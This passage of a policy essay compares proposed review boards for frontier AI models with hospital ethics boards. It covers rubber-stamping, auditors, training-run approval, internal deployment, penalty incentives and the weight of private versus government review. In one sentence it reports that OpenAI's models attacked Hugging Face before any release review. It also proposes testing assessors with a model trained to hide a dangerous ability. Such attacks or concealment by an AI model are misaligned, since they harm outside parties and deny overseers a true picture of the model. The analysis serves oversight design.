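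### Rubber-stamping and inconsistent decisions

Rubber-stamping would be even harder to detect at an AI company than at a hospital. If a company released one major model every 110 days, its board would decide on about 17 releases in five years. A busy IRB may make that many decisions in a month. Approving all 17 would prove very little, because a board that refuses one model in six, on average, would still have about a 5 percent chance of approving 17 in a row.

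AI review boards would probably also be less consistent than IRBs. IRBs reach different decisions even under the same federal rules, whereas each AI developer writes its own rules. Two companies could find the same dangerous ability in their models and respond differently because they set different thresholds. State law does not remove these differences. The laws in California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A company can also change its own thresholds. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that the top three developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years.

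A national standard would help, but reviewers could still disagree about whether a model had met it. Khan points out that two of the main dangers, loss of human control and AI that improves itself, have no accepted measure.

In its work at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on one index of ability, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Under a hypothetical law requiring a pause when the rate of progress doubled, careful analysts using the same data could disagree about whether Anthropic had to stop.

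### Auditors before standards

Accreditation is weak evidence of how well IRBs make decisions, and AI developers are about to hire auditors before anyone has agreed on what the auditors should check. Under the White House accord, companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum internal standards, as Stan reported. Each company will set its own standards.

An auditor hired in December could check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but would have no shared standard for judging whether the framework is good enough. A developer could therefore write a weak framework, follow it perfectly and receive a clean audit. ARI would let accredited private firms check compliance, but only the government could judge whether a framework is adequate.

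Khan found no meaningful pool of outside firms qualified to audit frontier AI. The first firms to get this work could therefore become the established experts before anyone has tested their judgment, much as major drug companies trusted Coast IRB before GAO tested it undercover.

### What would be easier than overseeing medical research

One advantage of AI review would be the small number of developers. OHRP will never make a routine visit to most of the institutions it oversees, but a regulator overseeing five companies could keep staff at each one. Sexton put CAISI's budget at $15 million and called for at least $100 million a year. Split among five developers, $100 million would be $20 million each, though CAISI would have other work to pay for.

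Large training runs are also fairly easy to identify. A biosafety committee may never learn about an experiment unless the scientist reports it, but a company would struggle to hide a project that occupies thousands of chips for weeks. ARI would cover developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model intended to use at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Better methods will eventually let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, so ARI would have the regulator revise the computing threshold regularly.

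The reviewers could also be full-time experts. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. That is about 1,100 hours, at 40 hours a week. The members of an English ethics committee together spend about eight hours on each application or amendment. METR concentrated on one question about one company, so a complete review of a model would take more work. But if a release is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a developer can afford far more scrutiny than a university can give a small clinical trial.

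### When training starts and what counts as a change

An IRB reviews a drug trial before the first volunteer enrolls, but the start of an AI project is harder to identify. Developers run many small experiments before a large training run, then train the model further with reinforcement learning, and may keep modifying it after release. A review board would soon fall behind if it had to approve every small experiment, but if it waited for the finished model, it could not prevent an accident during training.

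A workable rule would require the board's approval before any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. The board could judge the run's security and monitoring, the model's internet access and the conditions under which training must stop, but not the finished model, because nobody would know yet what it could do. A biosafety committee similarly checks the containment for an altered microbe whose behavior it can't fully predict.

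Changes to a training run are harder to review. AI engineers make them constantly, so the board could not approve nearly all of them in advance, the way an IRB does. It would need a list of the changes that require its approval, which might include a large increase in computing power, new tools for the model, access to the live internet or weaker monitoring. In its June proposal, OpenAI recognized that a similar problem arises after release and called for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation.

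Continuing review would also have to happen more than once a year. An AI board could review a training run after it had used, say, 10 and 30 percent of its planned computing power, and whenever a test showed an unexpected ability.

| Point of review | Drug trial | Genetic engineering experiment | Possible rule for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | IRB approves before volunteers enroll | Biosafety committee approves many experiments in advance | Board approves runs above a set size |
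| Change | IRB approves before the researcher alters the protocol | Committee reviews a change that calls for different containment | Board approves changes on a fixed list |
| Continuing review | At least yearly for a trial like this | Periodic | At set points in training and after warning signs |
| Use of the result | FDA decides whether the company can sell the drug | Usually outside the committee's job | Board approves internal use, then public release |

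As the last row shows, an IRB does not decide whether a drug is safe enough to sell. An AI board would have to do both the IRB's job and part of the FDA's, or share the work with another body.

#### The gap before release

If a board reviewed models only before public release, the developer's staff could already have been using them for months. An unreleased model could help design its successor, and someone could steal its weights. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though it stressed how uncertain this was. Refusing release at that stage would keep the model from customers but could not undo the research the model had already sped up.

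OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before any release review would have taken place. Two months later, a coalition's letter asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment (ARI, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models at both stages, while the MONITOR Act would require approval only before release. OpenAI's proposal would have private assessors review internal use periodically, but they could not stop it.

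### Would a company still gain by skipping review?

Suppose a developer would gain $300 million by releasing a model a month early, without waiting for review. If anyone finds out, bad publicity will cost it $100 million, plus any fine. The expected penalty is that total multiplied by the chance of detection. These figures are invented, but the fines resemble the maximums in California ($1 million per violation) and Europe (3 percent of annual revenue, or $900 million for a company with revenue of $30 billion).

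| Invented case | Chance of detection | Penalty if detected | Expected penalty | Result of skipping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legal duty | 20% | $100 million | $20 million | $280 million ahead |
| Legal duty, small fine, many inspectors | 80% | $101 million | $81 million | $219 million ahead |
| Legal duty, large fine, few inspectors | 20% | $1 billion | $200 million | $100 million ahead |
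| Legal duty, large fine, many inspectors | 80% | $1 billion | $800 million | $500 million behind |

A company profits from skipping the review unless the law combines a large fine with a good chance of detection. The fine must be larger than the company's gain divided by the chance of detection. For a gain of $300 million, the fine must exceed $1.5 billion if the chance is 20 percent, but only $375 million if it is 80 percent.

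The power to withdraw a model would help by reducing what a company gains from skipping review. Suppose that in the case with a small fine and many inspectors, the regulator could also remove the model three days after release. The company would keep the full $300 million only if nobody caught it, and about $30 million otherwise. Its expected gain would fall to $84 million, so skipping the review would leave it only about $3 million ahead.

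The example leaves out a company's wish to avoid a disaster, which may be strong. But outsiders would bear most of the harm from a serious accident, so the company has less reason than the public to avoid one. The temptation would also grow if a rival were about to release a similar model.

### How good is the evidence for the remedies?

There is strong evidence that review can fail when reviewers can only advise. Researchers in Zurich disregarded their ethics committee's advice, Axon's chief executive overrode a majority of its ethics board, and Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the joint safety board had approved it. A binding veto would have given each of those reviewers a better chance of stopping the project. But a veto doesn't improve a reviewer's judgment. The Johns Hopkins board had one and still approved the study in which Ellen Roche died.

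**Seeded test cases** are the most direct way to find careless reviewers, as GAO showed when it got Coast to approve a fake surgical gel. However, only a few such tests exist, and they do not show that testing improves boards. An AI board that sees three or four models a year would recognize a fake one, so testers could instead plant a flaw in a real submission, such as a missing test result, and reveal it before the board's final decision. They could also give assessors a model trained to hide a dangerous ability.

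It is reasonable to send the riskiest projects to a national body, but there is little evidence for doing so. Some of NIH's escalation triggers for biosafety committees are easy to apply, but they missed the Boston University coronavirus experiment. An AI rule would need triggers that are just as easy to check, plus a duty to report dangers that no rule covers. ARI would require examiners to report any imminent risk of severe harm that the standards had missed. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would have given private verifiers 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. Sexton objected that the bill didn't require anyone to decide before release whether to block the model.

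If developers can't choose or pay their reviewers directly, the reviewers have less reason to please them. This argument is strong, but the record of paid IRBs doesn't show how large the benefit would be. ARI's plan would send developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator and rotate the reviewers. If enough qualified firms eventually existed, the developer would choose one for each type of risk and the government would assign another.

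A marked difference between the two firms' findings would prompt a closer look. That would give the regulator some of the evidence lost when a single IRB reviews a study. But the British exercises suggest that honest reviewers will often disagree, so a difference should not count as proof that one firm was lenient. ARI would put a firm's accreditation at risk only after a finding of bad faith.

There is little evidence that publishing a board's decisions improves its judgment, partly because biosafety committees have had to post their minutes only since mid-2025. AI companies also have more to redact, as METR's work at Anthropic showed. Khan suggests giving the regulator a confidential, unredacted version of each company's transparency report so that someone can check what the public version omits. Publishing the reasons for a decision would still be worthwhile because other reviewers could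 learn from them and critics could compare them with what happened later.

### The main objections

An outside team with good access can already reach conclusions independent of the developer's. METR, for example, thought that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold when the company thought they had not. This one case doesn't show that METR was right, or that it would catch every danger. The people who understand frontier models best often work for the companies that make them, so a regulator would have to recruit some of them at salaries below what they could earn in industry, and might later lose them back to the developers. Khan therefore recommends cooling-off periods and rules on recusal.

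Sharing secrets with outsiders creates a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A regulator holding several developers' secrets would be a more attractive target and would need much stronger security.

**Much of the review could happen during training to limit delays.** METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic equal 70 percent of the 110 days between major models, so a review that long could seriously delay releases if it began only after training ended. Some checks do not need to hold up a model at all. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of a company's decision-making to cause little delay, whereas tests of the model directly affect its release.

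Some reviews would still run late, so the law should specify what happens then. OpenAI's proposal would allow the release, which would reward a developer whose model is especially hard to evaluate. An indefinite hold would let an understaffed agency block a safe model. The limited extension Khan suggests is better than either, but the law would still have to specify what happens when the extension runs out. If a model shows signs of a catastrophic ability, the safer rule would be to keep it on hold and let the developer appeal to a court.

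**A veto would help less careful rivals.** This is a good reason not to ask one company to accept a veto alone. Anthropic has dropped its unilateral promise to pause, and OpenAI has kept the option of adjusting its rules in response to a competitor. A law covering every developer in the country would remove this competitive pressure among domestic companies.

American developers would still face foreign competition under a review board with real authority. The United States could restrict a foreign model's sale to Americans, but it could not stop training abroad or recall weights that people had already downloaded. How much this matters depends on how long reviews delay American developers. A four-week review would reduce a hypothetical six-month lead to about five months. If work on each new model had to wait for the previous review, six reviews would use up almost the whole lead. Foreign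 competition is a reason to review models during training and to seek agreements with other countries, but it is a weak reason to release a model that has just failed a test for catastrophic risk.

**Private assurers can't replace a regulator.** The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check developers' models or safety practices. Sexton thinks private reviewers might work faster and be harder for a president to manipulate. The Fable 5 order gives a practical reason to worry about such manipulation. But Sexton also warns that firms paid by the companies they audit could become rubber stamps, and that they would have less access to classified information than a government agency.

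ARI argues that no arrangement of private assurers can replace the government's authority to act when those assurers fail. The history of IRBs supports this, because a federal office had to halt research at Johns Hopkins after the local board failed. ARI would have the government do all the examinations at first and some of them permanently, so that it keeps its expertise and can compare its findings with those of private firms. Khan thinks government reviewers may also be faster to set up than a new auditing industry, because there are only about five developers.

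A regulator can be weak too, as OHRP has been since its staff shrank in 2025. Even with full legal power to block a model, an AI regulator would need enough staff to judge when to do so, and a budget that developers' allies in government could not easily cut.
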